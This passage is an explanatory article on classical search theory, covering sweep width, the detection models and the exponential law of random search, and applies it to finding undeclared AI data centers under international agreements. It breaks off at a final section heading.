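# Classical search theory and the search for hidden data centers

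## The problem of searching for something hidden

Search theory is the applied mathematics of looking for an object, called the target, whose location is uncertain. Search planners use it to estimate how likely a search is to succeed, and to decide where to look when they don't have enough time or money to look everywhere. American scientists worked out the core of the theory during the Second World War to help the Navy find enemy submarines, and rescue services, salvage crews and mineral prospectors later adopted it.

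A newer possible use is finding hidden data centers, the large buildings where companies house specialized chips. Developing the most powerful AI systems takes thousands of these chips. If states agreed to limit that development, each would want to know whether another was running a data center it had not reported.

### Wartime origins

In April 1942 the US Navy took on a small group of civilian scientists, soon known as the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, under the physicist Philip Morse. Operations research meant using scientific methods to find the best way to use military equipment in operations, as distinct from designing it. The group's first technical report was the "Preliminary Report on the Submarine Search Problem" (May 1942), by Morse, R. F. Rinehart and others. Morse recalled in *Search Theory* (1974) that the underlying question was how to use planes and ships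 efficiently to find submarines. A commander needed to know how wide a strip of sea a patrol could count as searched, what a number of haphazardly placed sweeps would achieve, and what to do about a moving submarine.

The scientists soon gave up the idea that a lookout or a radar set notices everything within a fixed range. Passing near a submarine gave only a chance of detecting it, which varied with distance, weather and the state of the sea. To make these chances usable, they summarized each sensor's performance as a single length, the sweep width. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) dates the concept to the spring of 1942. Morse later called this early theory rudimentary but judged that it gave the Navy better search plans than the intuitive tactics it replaced.

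Bernard Koopman, a mathematician at Columbia University, consolidated the May 1942 report and many of the group's other studies in *Search and Screening* (1946). Screening means placing escorts around a convoy so that a submarine cannot get close unnoticed. By then the group had learned a good deal about eyes, radar and sonar, but a commander also wanted to know how to divide a fixed number of flying hours over an ocean where a submarine was more likely to be in some places than others. The third chapter addresses that problem.

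Few people outside the Navy read the 1946 report. When Koopman (1957) published a reworked version of its third chapter in *The Theory of Search*, he still had to list the original as confidential. In a 1971 review of the field for Japanese readers, Kishi and Iida admired how well the report had organized the subject, and said researchers had paid it little attention because it was secret and its contents were purely naval. The theory reached the open literature mainly through three articles Koopman wrote in 1956 and 1957. In the first, *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases*, Koopman (1956) divided the subject into the geometry and motion of searcher and target, the chance that an instrument detects the target on a given pass, and the overall result, which a planner can try to improve.

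The best-known searches of the following decades were for objects that, like a data center, did not move. Richardson lists a hydrogen bomb lost in the Mediterranean near Palomares, Spain, in 1966; the nuclear submarine *Scorpion*, lost near the Azores in 1968; and unexploded ordnance in the Suez Canal in 1974.

### Containment, detection and their product

Koopman's work also underlies sea rescue planning, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains it in simplified form for rescue planners. A search succeeds only if the searchers look in the right place and notice the target once they are there, and each condition has its own probability.

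The probability of containment is the probability that the target lies inside the area being searched. The probability of detection is the probability that the searchers find the target if it is in that area. Multiplying them gives the probability that the search succeeds:

probability of success = probability of containment × probability of detection

Suppose investigators are sure that a hidden facility exists and believe there is a 0.7 probability that it is in a particular province. If it is there, their search of the province has a 0.8 probability of finding it. The probability that the search succeeds is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

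The remaining 0.44 combines a 0.30 chance that the facility is in another province with a 0.14 chance (0.7 × 0.2) that it is in this one and the searchers miss it. Better cameras or a second round of flights over the same province can reduce only the 0.14. Even with perfect sensors, the searchers would succeed just 70 percent of the time unless they also looked elsewhere.

A detection probability is easily misread on its own because it assumes that the target is in the area searched. In a Coast Guard example, an aircraft flying parallel tracks three nautical miles apart, at 500 feet in clear weather, has a 75 percent chance of spotting an eight-person life raft. If the raft has drifted out of the area, the crew will find nothing, however well they fly the pattern. The 75 percent measures how thoroughly they searched the area. Working out the chance of finding the raft also requires an estimate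 of the chance that it was there.

In the search for the *Scorpion*, one factor was good and the other poor. Two naval advisers described ways the submarine might have been lost, and Richardson turned their scenarios into a map that gave each cell of the sea floor a probability. Such a map is a location distribution, which is the set of probabilities the searcher assigns, before the search, to the target's possible locations. The search theorist Lawrence Stone spent seven weeks at sea advising on where to look. According to *Search Theory* (2017), INFORMS's profile of him, the wreck was found within 200 yards of the map's highest-probability cell. But the Navy lost the submarine in May and didn't find it until October. The sonar was poor, the crew had trouble steering the sled that carried the instruments, and the only sensor that worked well was a short-range camera.

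### Search effort and coverage

A searcher can always raise the probability of containment to 100 percent by enlarging the search area, but a larger area takes more effort to search. Search effort is the resources the searcher uses to look. For an aircraft, planners usually measure it as the length of track flown multiplied by the sweep width, which gives an area. Hours of an image analyst's time and visits by inspectors also count as effort.

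Coverage is the area effectively swept divided by the area to be searched. An aircraft with a sweep width of 2 kilometers that flies 300 kilometers of track effectively sweeps 600 square kilometers. If the search area is 1,000 square kilometers, the coverage is 0.6. Coverage can exceed 1 because a crew can fly over the same ground several times.

With a fixed amount of effort, enlarging the search area therefore raises the probability of containment but lowers the probability of detection. Suppose an idealized searcher never overlaps tracks, never misses a target inside the swept strip, and has enough effort to cover exactly 600 square kilometers. If the searcher picks a 600-square-kilometer area with a 0.7 chance of holding the target, coverage is 1, detection is certain, and the probability of success is 0.7. If the searcher spreads the same effort evenly over 1,200 square kilometers with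 a 0.9 chance of holding the target, coverage and the probability of detection both fall to 0.5, and the probability of success falls to 0.45.

Real searchers overlap their tracks and miss things, and their returns diminish. Morse treated diminishing returns as a property of every well-organized search. A sensible searcher starts with the most promising look and then takes the next most promising, so each further unit of effort adds less to the probability of detection than the one before. As coverage accumulates over repeated sweeps, that probability rises more and more slowly toward 1. The exponential law, derived in a later section, gives one exact form of this curve.

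In the classical problem, a searcher has a given amount of effort and must allocate it to maximize the overall probability of finding the object (de Guenin, 1961, *Optimum Distribution of Effort*).

### Detection and recognition

Detection, in the narrow sense, happens when a searcher picks up a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, a sound in an earphone, or a large roof in a satellite photograph. Recognition is the correct judgment that the target caused the signal. When the Coast Guard multiplies the probability of containment by the probability of detection, it counts a detection only if the searcher also recognizes the target. The detection probabilities above use the same definition.

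Morse's example is a person looking for a book on a large set of shelves. The person sees what looks like the right title, goes closer, perhaps takes the book down, and finds that it is the wrong one. Morse reported that people searching randomly arranged shelves get through between 100 and 200 books a minute, including the time lost to such false alarms. A searcher with equally good eyesight will search more slowly where there are more look-alikes.

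Searchers can sometimes use extra information to identify an object when a single sensor detection is not enough. The International Ice Patrol, which tracks icebergs in the North Atlantic, uses an airborne radar that detects ships as well as ice. Its operators fly overlapping sweeps so that they normally detect each object at least twice, then work out the object's course and speed. They can then distinguish ships from icebergs without seeing them.

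Recognizing a data center may well be the harder half of the search. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, names cooling equipment as the main feature that separates a data center from other buildings. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. Underground facilities pose a similar difficulty, because methods that reveal underground construction may be unable to show whether the result is a data center, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes.

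### The classical assumptions

Morse warned in 1974 that "search" covers very different activities, from hunting for a lost child on a mountainside to pursuing a fugitive who keeps changing his hiding place. He thought each practical case would need its own detailed analysis. The theory's simplest and best-understood results rest on four assumptions, and the usefulness of those results for finding data centers depends on how closely each assumption holds.

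1. One target exists. The planner starts from an area that contains the target with probability 100 percent, so a failed search of one part only makes the other parts likelier. Nowhere in that arithmetic is there room for the possibility that there was nothing to find. Rescue planners do meet false reports of ships in distress, and a state suspected of hiding a data center may have none, or several. Richardson, writing in 1986, still counted searches with multiple targets or false targets among the field's unsolved problems.

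2. The target neither moves nor reacts. Wartime submarines did both, and the theory took decades to catch up with them: Richardson writes that until shortly before 1986 almost every optimization problem with a moving target was intractable. Drifting, at least, is indifferent to the searcher. Evasion is harder to model, and the 2017 profile of Stone mentions that his new book on moving targets, written with two colleagues, had just one chapter on targets that try to help or elude the searcher. A data center stays where it is, but its owner can pick the site and disguise the building with the searcher's methods in mind.

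3. The searcher knows the location probabilities. For the *Scorpion* they came from expert judgment, and this troubled Koopman, who objected to subjective probabilities. Stone's reply was that the theory is hard to apply without them. The profile's author goes further and calls it apparently impossible, since a searcher with enough data to do without judgment would hardly need to search. For hidden data centers even the outline of the map is open to argument. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could evade an agreement by building under the sea, which would add coastal waters to the places worth considering.

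4. The searcher knows how well the sensor performs. Morse took this as given and left its measurement to trials or to the theory of signal detection. The Navy could run such trials. When German submarines began to use the snorkel, a breathing tube that let them run their diesel engines while submerged, Morse's group helped to measure radar performance against a mock-up. Known data centers can serve as test targets for satellites and analysts, but most of their owners made no attempt to escape notice, so good results against them may say little about a facility built to be missed.

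### The search for undeclared data centers

States have reason to ask for proof before they accept limits on AI, because a state that held back while a rival secretly went ahead could end up at a disadvantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into several parts. Most concern activity inside data centers that inspectors already know about, but one is verifying that no actor has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of AI chips, that it could use to break the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* defines success as leaving no facility above the agreement's size threshold unknown, and adds that the task becomes intractable as that threshold falls. An undeclared data center here means a computing facility that a state has not reported, although an agreement requires it to.

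A wartime patrol succeeded when it found a submarine, but a search under an AI agreement would usually find nothing if all goes well. The other parties would then have to decide how much that should reassure them. That depends on the probability that the search would have found an undeclared data center had there been one anywhere in the country. If that probability is 0.56, as in the example of the province, the search would miss a hidden data center 44 times in 100, so finding nothing is weak evidence of compliance. At 0.95, it would miss one 5 times in 100, and finding nothing would be much stronger evidence.

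## Sweep width: summarizing a sensor in one number

To calculate a figure such as 0.56 or 0.95 for a search, a planner first needs to know how likely the sensor is to detect the target on one pass, and from how far to the side. The sweep width summarizes this in one number. The simplest way to see where it comes from is to follow one aircraft flying in a straight line past one boat.

### The lateral range curve

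The boat's lateral range is its perpendicular distance from the aircraft's track. A lateral range curve, written p(x), gives the probability that the crew detects the boat at some moment during the pass if its lateral range is x. Values of x are negative to the left of the track and positive to the right. For most sensors the curve is highest near the track and falls away on both sides. Morse described an exception in radar flights over rough seas or thick woods, where stray echoes can be worst straight ahead, so that the crew is most likely to detect a target some way off to the side.

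Lateral range puts hits and misses on the same scale, whereas the distance at which the crew first saw the boat exists only for hits. Koester, Cooper and colleagues (2004), in *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue*, a field study of searches for lost people, point out that a miss occurs at every distance down to the closest approach. Lateral range also absorbs the small accidents of a search, such as a gust of rain or a lookout who glances away just as a gap opens in the trees.

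### From a curve to a length

Suppose that boats lie scattered evenly over the sea, N to the square kilometer, and that the aircraft flies L kilometers. A narrow strip at lateral range x, with width dx, contains N × L × dx boats, and the crew detects a fraction p(x) of them. Adding up all the strips gives

expected detections = N × L × ∫ p(x) dx

where the integral runs over all lateral distances on both sides. The integral is the sweep width:

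W = ∫ p(x) dx

A probability has no units and dx is a distance, so W is a distance too. On a graph it is the area under the lateral range curve.

In place of the crew, a perfect sensor that detects everything within W/2 on either side of the track and nothing beyond would find every boat in a strip W wide and L long, or N × L × W boats. The real crew found the same number, on average. This is what it means for a sensor to have a sweep width of 2 kilometers, even if there is no strip of sea in which it finds everything.

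Koester and colleagues give an example with searchers on foot. One group finds every object within 10 meters of its path and none farther out, so its sweep width is 20 meters. A second group finds half of the objects within 20 meters of its path and none farther out. Its strip holds twice as many objects, so it finds the same number as the first group, and its sweep width is also 20 meters. The second group misses as many objects within 10 meters of its path as it finds farther out.

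Sweep width is therefore different from a sensor's maximum detection range. A small bright object may be visible from very far away in the right light but still be harder to find, on average, than a large dull one. Sweep width also leaves out the shape of the curve. The U.S. Coast Guard warns that sensors with equal sweep widths are equivalent only for a single pass through targets spread evenly over a wide area. Searchers usually fly several tracks close together, and the curve's shape then affects the probability of detection that a given coverage produces.

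### Three models of detection

The definite-range law describes a perfect sensor, which always detects a target within a distance r on either side and never detects one beyond it. The curve is therefore a rectangle of height 1, and W = 2r. The sweep width is the width of a real strip on the ground only in this case.

The M-beta model uses a lower rectangle. The probability of detection is M everywhere inside a strip of total width β and zero outside, so W = Mβ. A sensor that never misses within 1 kilometer has a sweep width of 2 kilometers, as do sensors that detect half of all targets within 2 kilometers or a quarter within 4.

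The Coast Guard considers both rectangles unrealistic for most sensors, except possibly some electronic ones. Overhead photography may be another exception, because a camera can record everything in its frame at roughly the same quality. If each image covered a strip 10 kilometers wide, and an analyst recognized a certain kind of facility in 60 percent of the images that contained one, the sweep width would be 6 kilometers.

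Neither rectangle resembles eyesight, which becomes less reliable with distance. Koopman derived a third model, the inverse cube law, from the geometry of a lookout in an aircraft searching for a ship's wake. He assumed that the lookout's chance of noticing the wake at any instant is proportional to the solid angle it fills, which is how much of the field of view it takes up.

Let the aircraft fly at height h, and let s be the straight-line distance from the lookout to the wake. Treat the wake as a flat rectangle with length a, pointing toward the lookout, and width b. The width fills an angle of b/s. The length looks foreshortened, because the lookout sees it at a slant, and fills only ah/s². Multiplying the two angles gives abh/s³. The wake's area ab can go into a constant k, together with everything else that stays fixed during the flight, such as the weather, the wake's contrast with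 the sea and the lookout's skill. The detection rate, or probability of detection per unit of time, is then

γ = kh/s³

When the horizontal distance r to the wake is much greater than the aircraft's altitude, s is nearly equal to r, and the rate is close to kh/r³. Doubling the distance then cuts the rate to about an eighth.

The next step adds up these chances over the whole pass. The aircraft flies at speed v, and the wake lies at lateral range x. At a time t before or after the closest approach, the aircraft is a distance vt along the track from that point, so r² = x² + v²t². Adding up the rate over all times gives

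F(x) = ∫ kh/(x² + v²t²)^(3/2) dt = 2kh/(vx²)

In each short interval dt the lookout fails to see the wake with probability 1 − γdt. The probability of failing throughout the pass is the product of all these terms, which is e^(−F(x)). The lateral range curve is what remains:

p(x) = 1 − e^(−2kh/(vx²))

To find the area under it, write c for 2kh/v. Integrating by parts and substituting u = 1/x turns the area into 4c times the integral of e^(−cu²) from zero to infinity. That is a standard integral, equal to half the square root of π/c. The result is

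W = 2√(πc) = 2√(2πkh/v)

Putting W back into the curve gives p(x) = 1 − e^(−W²/(4πx²)), the probability that an inverse cube sensor detects a target at lateral range x. The sensor detects 72 percent of targets at a lateral range of W/4, 27 percent at W/2 and 8 percent at W. It misses about 30 percent of the targets inside the strip of width W, and detects an equal number outside the strip.

Because W is proportional to the square root of k, doubling k increases W by only about 41 percent. Morse notes that n independent lookouts on the same track multiply k by n, so a crew needs four times as many lookouts to double its sweep width. Much of the extra looking is wasted on targets near the track that the first lookout would have seen anyway, and the detection rate far from the track is so low that doubling it adds few detections.

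The same square root applies to other changes. Morse assumed a lookout who watches only the sea ahead, which halves the exponent and reduces W by 29 percent. Doubling the speed also reduces W by 29 percent, but the aircraft covers ground twice as fast, so the area it effectively sweeps in an hour rises by 41 percent. Flying higher increases W as long as the altitude is small compared with W, but Morse calculated that climbing beyond a certain height reduces it.

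### Measuring sweep width

Nobody can look up k for a tired lookout on a hazy afternoon. Researchers could calculate it by measuring the detection rate at every distance, but the Coast Guard estimates that this takes orders of magnitude more data than measuring the sweep width, W. Trials therefore usually measure W or the lateral range curve directly.

Morse gave a recipe. Mark out a straight course through the middle of a band of ground or sea at least three times as wide as the best guess at W, and at least ten times as long as it is wide. Scatter T dummy targets over the band, evenly but without a pattern that a searcher could guess. Send an observer down the course to note the position of everything he takes for a target, then strike out the false alarms. If the band has width D and the observer found n of the T targets, the estimate is

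W = nD/T

An observer who finds 12 of 60 targets in a band 3 kilometers wide has a sweep width of about 0.6 kilometers. Twelve detections are too few for a reliable estimate, so the organizers should send more observers, none of whom knows where the targets are or what the others found. Morse thought that about 100 detections in total were enough for a reasonable estimate of W. Plotting a rough lateral range curve takes 500 to 1,000 detections and a record of each target's lateral range.

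He insisted on realistic conditions because aircraft using wartime radar against German submarines achieved only a third to a half of the sweep widths that manufacturers claimed from laboratory measurements. The manufacturers' experts had tested well-tuned sets, while the servicemen on patrol were tired and their sets were worn. If planners had relied on the claims, their searches would have had large gaps.

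Estimating sweep width depends on the number of targets available as well as the number found. In *Empirical Sweep Width Analysis (Air to Surface)*, William Hadley Richardson (1968; not the Richardson of the 1986 survey) tried to estimate it without the first number. He had 3,861 reports of boats and ships that aircrews had sighted in the course of their work, with the weather, altitude and distance, but no record of how many vessels the crews had flown past without noticing. He therefore assumed that at every lateral range there had been at least as many vessels as the largest number sighted at any one range, which gave him only an upper limit on W. A list of data centers that analysts have already found in satellite images likewise doesn't show how many they missed.

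### A sea trial and a land trial

The Coast Guard later ran controlled trials. *Analysis of Visual Detection Performance for 16-Foot Boat and Life Raft Targets* (Edwards, Mazour and colleagues, 1980) covers the first four, from 1978 and 1979. Nearly all the data came from Block Island Sound, off the coasts of Rhode Island and New York. Each morning a support vessel anchored small open boats and life rafts at planned positions. Cutters (patrol vessels 82 or 95 feet long), smaller boats, helicopters and airplanes then searched as they would on a real mission.

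A radio ranging system tracked most of the searchers and fixed the targets' positions, so that analysts knew lateral ranges to about 0.1 nautical miles for misses as well as detections. An observer on board each craft logged every sighting. The organizers aimed for about six detection opportunities an hour, a compromise between gathering data quickly and overloading the lookouts. In about 528 hours of searching, they recorded 2,234 opportunities, from which they estimated sweep widths. Some of the results, in nautical miles, were:

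| Searcher | Orange raft with canopy, excellent conditions | Same raft, fair conditions | White 16-foot boat, excellent conditions | Same boat, fair conditions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cutter | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 41- or 44-foot boat | 4.6 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Helicopter | 3.7 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Airplane | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 |

"Fair" conditions meant a 10-knot wind instead of 5, a 2-foot swell and an overcast sky, with visibility of 15 nautical miles in both cases. The change was modest, but sweep widths fell by about 40 to 60 percent. The ranking of searchers also depended on the target. In fair conditions, a cutter did better than a helicopter against the raft but worse against the white boat. A sweep width therefore applies only to a particular combination of sensor, target and conditions, and a planner needs a new one if any of the three changes. The trials included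 little or no searching in winds above 20 knots, swells above 4 feet or visibility below 5 nautical miles, the conditions for which planners would most like to have data.

In *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a review of land rescue methods, Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003) criticized an influential set of experiments from 1974. The experimenter had grouped together objects that differed widely in how easy they were to see, and had related detection to the spacing between searchers rather than to the distance between a searcher and the object. The resulting rules contradicted search theory.

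Koester and colleagues then ran five trials in 2004, one each in Washington, California and New Mexico, and two in Virginia in different seasons. The courses were between 2.1 and 3.9 kilometers long. The team placed adult-sized manikins at random distances from the path, some orange and white, some blue, and some green. On two courses they added small clues, a glove or a hat. The 116 searchers were mostly experienced volunteers, and each walked with a companion who recorded their reports. To estimate W, the analysts found the distance from the path at which the number of misses closer in equaled the number of detections farther out, and doubled it.

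For the orange and white manikin, W ranged from 36 meters in dense Washington forest to 142 meters in a leafless Virginia wood. Koester and colleagues call the 142 meters highly suspect because it is based on only four manikins. In Washington, W was 17 meters for the green manikin and 8 for the glove. Ten riders also searched the California course on horseback. Their sweep width was smaller than the walkers' for orange and white manikins (57 meters versus 82) but larger for green ones (22 versus 16), perhaps because the green ones were along an easy dirt road where the riders could look around instead of managing their horses.

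Koester and colleagues report that the estimates settled down after about 100 detection opportunities. Their summer data from Virginia support this: the estimate for the orange and white manikin was 73 meters after 98 opportunities and 73 meters after 434. But in the California data, the estimate for the same kind of manikin rose from 70 meters after 105 opportunities to 82 meters after 255. The number of opportunities also makes a trial look larger than it is. The 434 opportunities in Virginia came from 31 people walking past the same 14 manikins, so an unlucky choice of hiding places would have affected everyone's results.

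Full trials are slow, so rescue planners would like a shortcut. *Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width* (Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues, 2014) reports a robust correlation in ten land experiments between W and the distance at which a person can see the object. A team can measure that distance without running a formal trial. However, the correlation was observed for particular kinds of objects and terrain, and no derivation supports extending it to others.

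### Where the inverse cube law fails

For about fifty years the Coast Guard based its search planning on the inverse cube law, although the Coast Guard itself says the law's assumptions are plainly false in the vast majority of rescue searches. The law assumes that the target leaves a wake, which few people in distress do. It predicts detection surprisingly well in good conditions, with parallel tracks and fairly large targets. In poor conditions, or with small targets, it generally overestimates detection.

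Part of the trouble is that rafts stand up from the surface. Lamar (1946), in *Vision in Air Sea Rescue Search*, distinguished upright targets from those that lie flat on the water, such as wakes. A flat target looks less foreshortened from higher up, which is why the observer's altitude, h, appears in the inverse cube law, but an upright target doesn't gain this advantage. The average distance at which observers who knew where to look could see one type of manned raft showed no trend with altitude: it was 1.55 nautical miles at 500 feet, 1.88 at 1,500, 1.55 at 2,000 and 1.77 at 3,000.

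The later sea trials agree with Lamar. Edwards and colleagues found no significant difference in W between aircraft searching for rafts at 500 feet and at 1,000 feet, where the formula predicts a 41 percent increase. They had fewer data for rafts than for boats, so they could have missed a small effect. The effect of speed also differed from the prediction. For airplanes, W multiplied by speed stayed roughly constant, so flying faster gained nothing, while cutters, boats and helicopters could go as fast as conditions allowed without losing sweep width. The formula predicts an effect between these two.

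The law also makes detection certain at a lateral range of zero, but searchers can miss an object directly in their path. In one of the Virginia trials, a bulldozer strayed onto the course and ran over a green manikin. Two searchers, distracted by the bulldozer, then walked across the manikin without noticing it. Koester and colleagues reasonably excluded the data for that manikin, although distractions also occur in real searches.

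### What a trial with concealed buildings would need

A similar trial for hidden data centers would need concealed buildings whose locations the organizers know but the analysts do not. A cooperating government could offer some of its own disguised sites, or the organizers could alter ordinary warehouses to look like data centers with hidden cooling equipment. Editing fake buildings into satellite images would be much cheaper, but it would test only the analysts, and only against disguises the editor had thought of.

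If the images show everything in the frame about equally well, lateral range hardly matters. The trial would then mainly estimate M, the fraction of concealed sites that analysts recognize, and W would be M times the width of the strip photographed. The organizers would have to separate the results by site size and method of concealment to avoid the lumping that spoiled the land experiments of 1974. They would also have to count false alarms and the hours spent checking them.

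The number of sites would be the hardest requirement to meet. Five analysts who each examine the same 20 sites provide 100 detection opportunities but only 20 examples of concealment, and each further combination of size and disguise needs its own set of sites. The rarity of real targets is also a problem, because analysts who know that one image in ten contains a target will probably stay more alert than analysts who go for months without seeing one.

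It is unclear whether anyone has published such a trial. Armed forces have good reason to test their analysts against camouflaged buildings and to keep the results secret. Without results from a trial, a planner has to treat the sweep width as uncertain, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that no data center is there.

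## The exponential law of random search

Sweep width describes a sensor on a single pass. A planner also needs the probability of finding a target in a large area after many kilometers of track, which depends on how the searcher arranges the tracks. The simplest rule comes from assuming that the searcher places them at random.

Suppose an aircraft with a sweep width of 10 kilometers flies at 200 kilometers an hour for 5 hours over an area of 10,000 square kilometers. It flies 1,000 kilometers of track and effectively sweeps 10,000 square kilometers, so the coverage is 1. With a perfect sensor and no overlaps, the crew would find any target in the area. If they fly at random, they will cross their own path repeatedly and leave some places unsearched.

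### Deriving the law

The aircraft's track can be modeled as 20 straight pieces, each 50 kilometers long, placed independently and at random over the area. Each piece sweeps 500 square kilometers, or 5 percent of the area, so it misses the target with probability 0.95. The probability that all 20 pieces miss is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 0.36, so the search succeeds with probability of about 0.64.

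In general, let the track have length L, the sensor sweep width W and the area size A. If the track consists of n equal pieces, each one sweeps an area of WL/n and misses the target with probability 1 − WL/(nA). The probability that they all miss is

(1 − WL/(nA))^n

As n grows, this expression approaches e^(−WL/A), where e is about 2.718. Since WL/A is the coverage, C, the probability of detection is

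P = 1 − e^(−C)

The random search law gives a 63 percent probability of detection at a coverage of 1. At that coverage, the crew sweeps each point once on average, but because their tracks are random, they miss 37 percent of the area, sweep another 37 percent exactly once, and sweep the remaining 26 percent at least twice.

The derivation treats the sensor as perfect out to a distance of W/2 on either side, but Morse showed that any lateral range curve with sweep width W gives the same result. When a piece of track falls at random, the target is equally likely to be at any lateral range, so the average detection probability depends on the curve only through the area under it, which is W. Two sensors with equal sweep widths therefore do equally well in a random search, even if their curves have different shapes.

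### The assumptions and their critics

The U.S. Coast Guard sets out three assumptions behind Koopman's derivation:

1. The target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area.
2. The searcher's path is random, in the sense that pieces of it that are not too close together fall independently of one another.
3. On any piece that is short compared with the whole path but much longer than the detection range, the sensor always detects a target within W/2 of the path and never detects one farther away.

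Morse's argument makes the third assumption unnecessary. The first is stronger than necessary, because if the pieces fall evenly over the area, each has the same chance of passing over the target wherever the target is. The calculation also assumes that W is the same throughout the area and that the searcher can reach all of it. But the result depends most on the second assumption, which is vaguely worded.

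Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, found a contradiction in this derivation. The pieces have to be long enough to fall independently, because a ship cannot be in two unrelated places an instant apart, yet the last step lets n grow without limit, which shrinks the pieces to nothing. The objection is correct but makes very little difference to a planner. In the example, stopping at 20 pieces gave 64 percent, against 63 percent in the limit, and pieces 50 kilometers long could well be independent.

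The problem is more serious if even the longer pieces of the path are related. Shubert replaced Koopman's path with a Wiener process, the mathematical limit of a walk made of tiny random steps, and worked out the case of a searcher moving back and forth along a narrow strait. Such a searcher spends much of the time on water already searched. The probability of detection at first grows with the square root of time, whereas under the exponential law it grows in proportion to time. Doubling the length of the strait roughly quadruples the average time to detection, while under the exponential law it would only double it.

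This test is harsh because a searcher in a strait, unlike one on the open sea, has to cross old water to reach new water, and Shubert conceded that no real craft could follow a Wiener path. The exponential shape can also hold despite a good deal of retracing. According to Physics Today's *The universal statistics of random searches*, the time random walkers take to reach a given target follows an exponential distribution once it is averaged over all starting positions. But a planner couldn't calculate the average time for such a walker from W, L and A alone.

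Kaufman (1976), in *An Analysis of the Search and Detection Problem*, objected for a similar reason. He wrote that Koopman's formula avoids some difficult integrals only by ignoring any connection between one part of the searcher's path and the next. Kaufman proposed listing a family of simple paths that the target might take, calculating the result for each, and averaging the results weighted by each path's probability. His method keeps the connections, but the planner has to supply the probabilities.

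### Searching a bookcase

The exponential law also describes a person looking for something by eye. The eyes rest on one spot for a quarter to half a second, then jump to another, and see nothing during the jump. Only the central few degrees of vision pick up fine detail. If each pause, or glimpse, falls at random and has a small probability g of revealing the target, then n glimpses reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − g)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−gn) by the same reasoning as for the pieces of track.

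Morse reported that experiments with a bookcase approximately confirm this. If the case holds N books in random order, the probability that a person finds the right one within t minutes is

P = 1 − e^(−rt/N)

where r is the effective search rate, 100 to 200 books a minute. At 150 books a minute, someone facing 1,000 books has a 53 percent chance of finding the right one within 5 minutes and a 78 percent chance within 10. A person who could read the spines in order at the same rate, without skipping any, would be certain to find it in less than 7 minutes.

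The agreement is a little surprising, because people don't only glance at random. They also stop to check likely titles, and each check depends on the glance before it. Nobody had analyzed how this should change the formula. Morse assumed that checking wrong books lowers r but doesn't change the shape of the curve, and the bookcase results supported him. However, he didn't give the spread of search times, so it is hard to judge how closely the results fit the curve.

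The same formula could describe an analyst looking through satellite photographs, with r as the number of square kilometers searched in an hour. The rate would have to account for the time spent ruling out warehouses and factories, so a rate measured in empty countryside would be too high for an industrial region.

### Three detection functions compared

A crew that flies a regular pattern can have a better than 63 percent chance of finding the target in the same 5 hours. Suppose the 10,000 square kilometers form a square, 100 kilometers on a side, and the crew flies ten parallel tracks across it, 10 kilometers apart. A definite-range sensor, which detects everything within 5 kilometers of the track, is then certain to find the target.

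A sensor that follows the inverse cube law, Koopman's model of a lookout in an aircraft, does less well. It sometimes misses a target between two tracks, and sometimes detects one that a neighboring track has already revealed. To find the chance of missing the target on every track, the planner multiplies the separate chances, which means adding their exponents. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, worked out the sum for a large number of tracks spaced a distance S apart. For a target at a distance x from one of them, the probability of a miss is e^(−F), where

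F = (π/4) × (W/S)² / sin²(πx/S)

When S equals W, the crew is certain to detect a target directly on a track but has only a 54 percent chance of detecting one midway between two tracks. For parallel tracks W/S is the coverage, C, and averaging over all positions gives

P = erf(C√π/2)

The error function, erf(u), is 2/√π times the integral of e^(−t²) from 0 to u. At a coverage of 1 the formula gives 79 percent. With other flying times, the three detection functions give:

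| Flying time | Coverage | Parallel tracks, definite-range sensor | Parallel tracks, inverse cube sensor | Random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 hours | 0.5 | 50% | 47% | 39% |
| 5 hours | 1 | 100% | 79% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 2 | 100% | 99% | 86% |
| 15 hours | 3 | 100% | over 99.9% | 95% |

At low coverage the search pattern matters little, because a crew that has searched only a small part of the area seldom overlaps its own tracks. The difference in detection probability between the definite-range sensor and random search is greatest at a coverage of 1. The difference looks larger when measured in effort. The Coast Guard calculates that a 79 percent chance of detection takes a coverage of 0.79 with the definite-range sensor, 1.0 with the inverse cube sensor and 1.56 with random search. For this aircraft, that means about 4, 5 and 8 hours of flying.

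### Diminishing returns

With the definite-range sensor, the crew gains in strict proportion to its effort until it has covered the whole area, and after that it gains nothing. In a random search the gains shrink from the start. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, used this to derive the exponential law a second way. Suppose the search has so far succeeded with probability P, and the crew adds a small amount of coverage, dC. If the target is still undetected, which has probability 1 − P, the extra effort detects it with probability dC. Therefore

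dP/dC = 1 − P

and the solution that starts from zero is P = 1 − e^(−C). An extra 0.01 of coverage adds a full percentage point at the beginning of the search, about 0.37 of a point at a coverage of 1, and 0.14 of a point at a coverage of 2.

In each 5 hours of flying, the crew has a 63 percent chance of finding a target it has so far missed. The first 5 hours therefore add 63 percentage points to the total chance of finding the target, the next 5 add 23, and the 5 after that add about 9. The gains shrink because more and more of the crew's track lies over places it has already searched, even if the crew is as alert in the fifteenth hour as in the first.

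A 90 percent chance of detection requires a coverage of 2.3, a 99 percent chance requires 4.6, and a 99.9 percent chance requires 6.9. Each tenfold reduction in the chance of a miss takes this aircraft another 11.5 hours of searching.

Morse found an exception to steadily diminishing returns in radar searches where the crew detects targets best some way off to the side. As the crew flies its parallel tracks closer together, the strips of good detection on neighboring tracks come to coincide, and further effort adds almost nothing. If the tracks move closer still, the probability of detection begins to rise again. A planner who stopped before that rise would wrongly conclude that more searching was useless.

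### Why orderly searches give nearly random results

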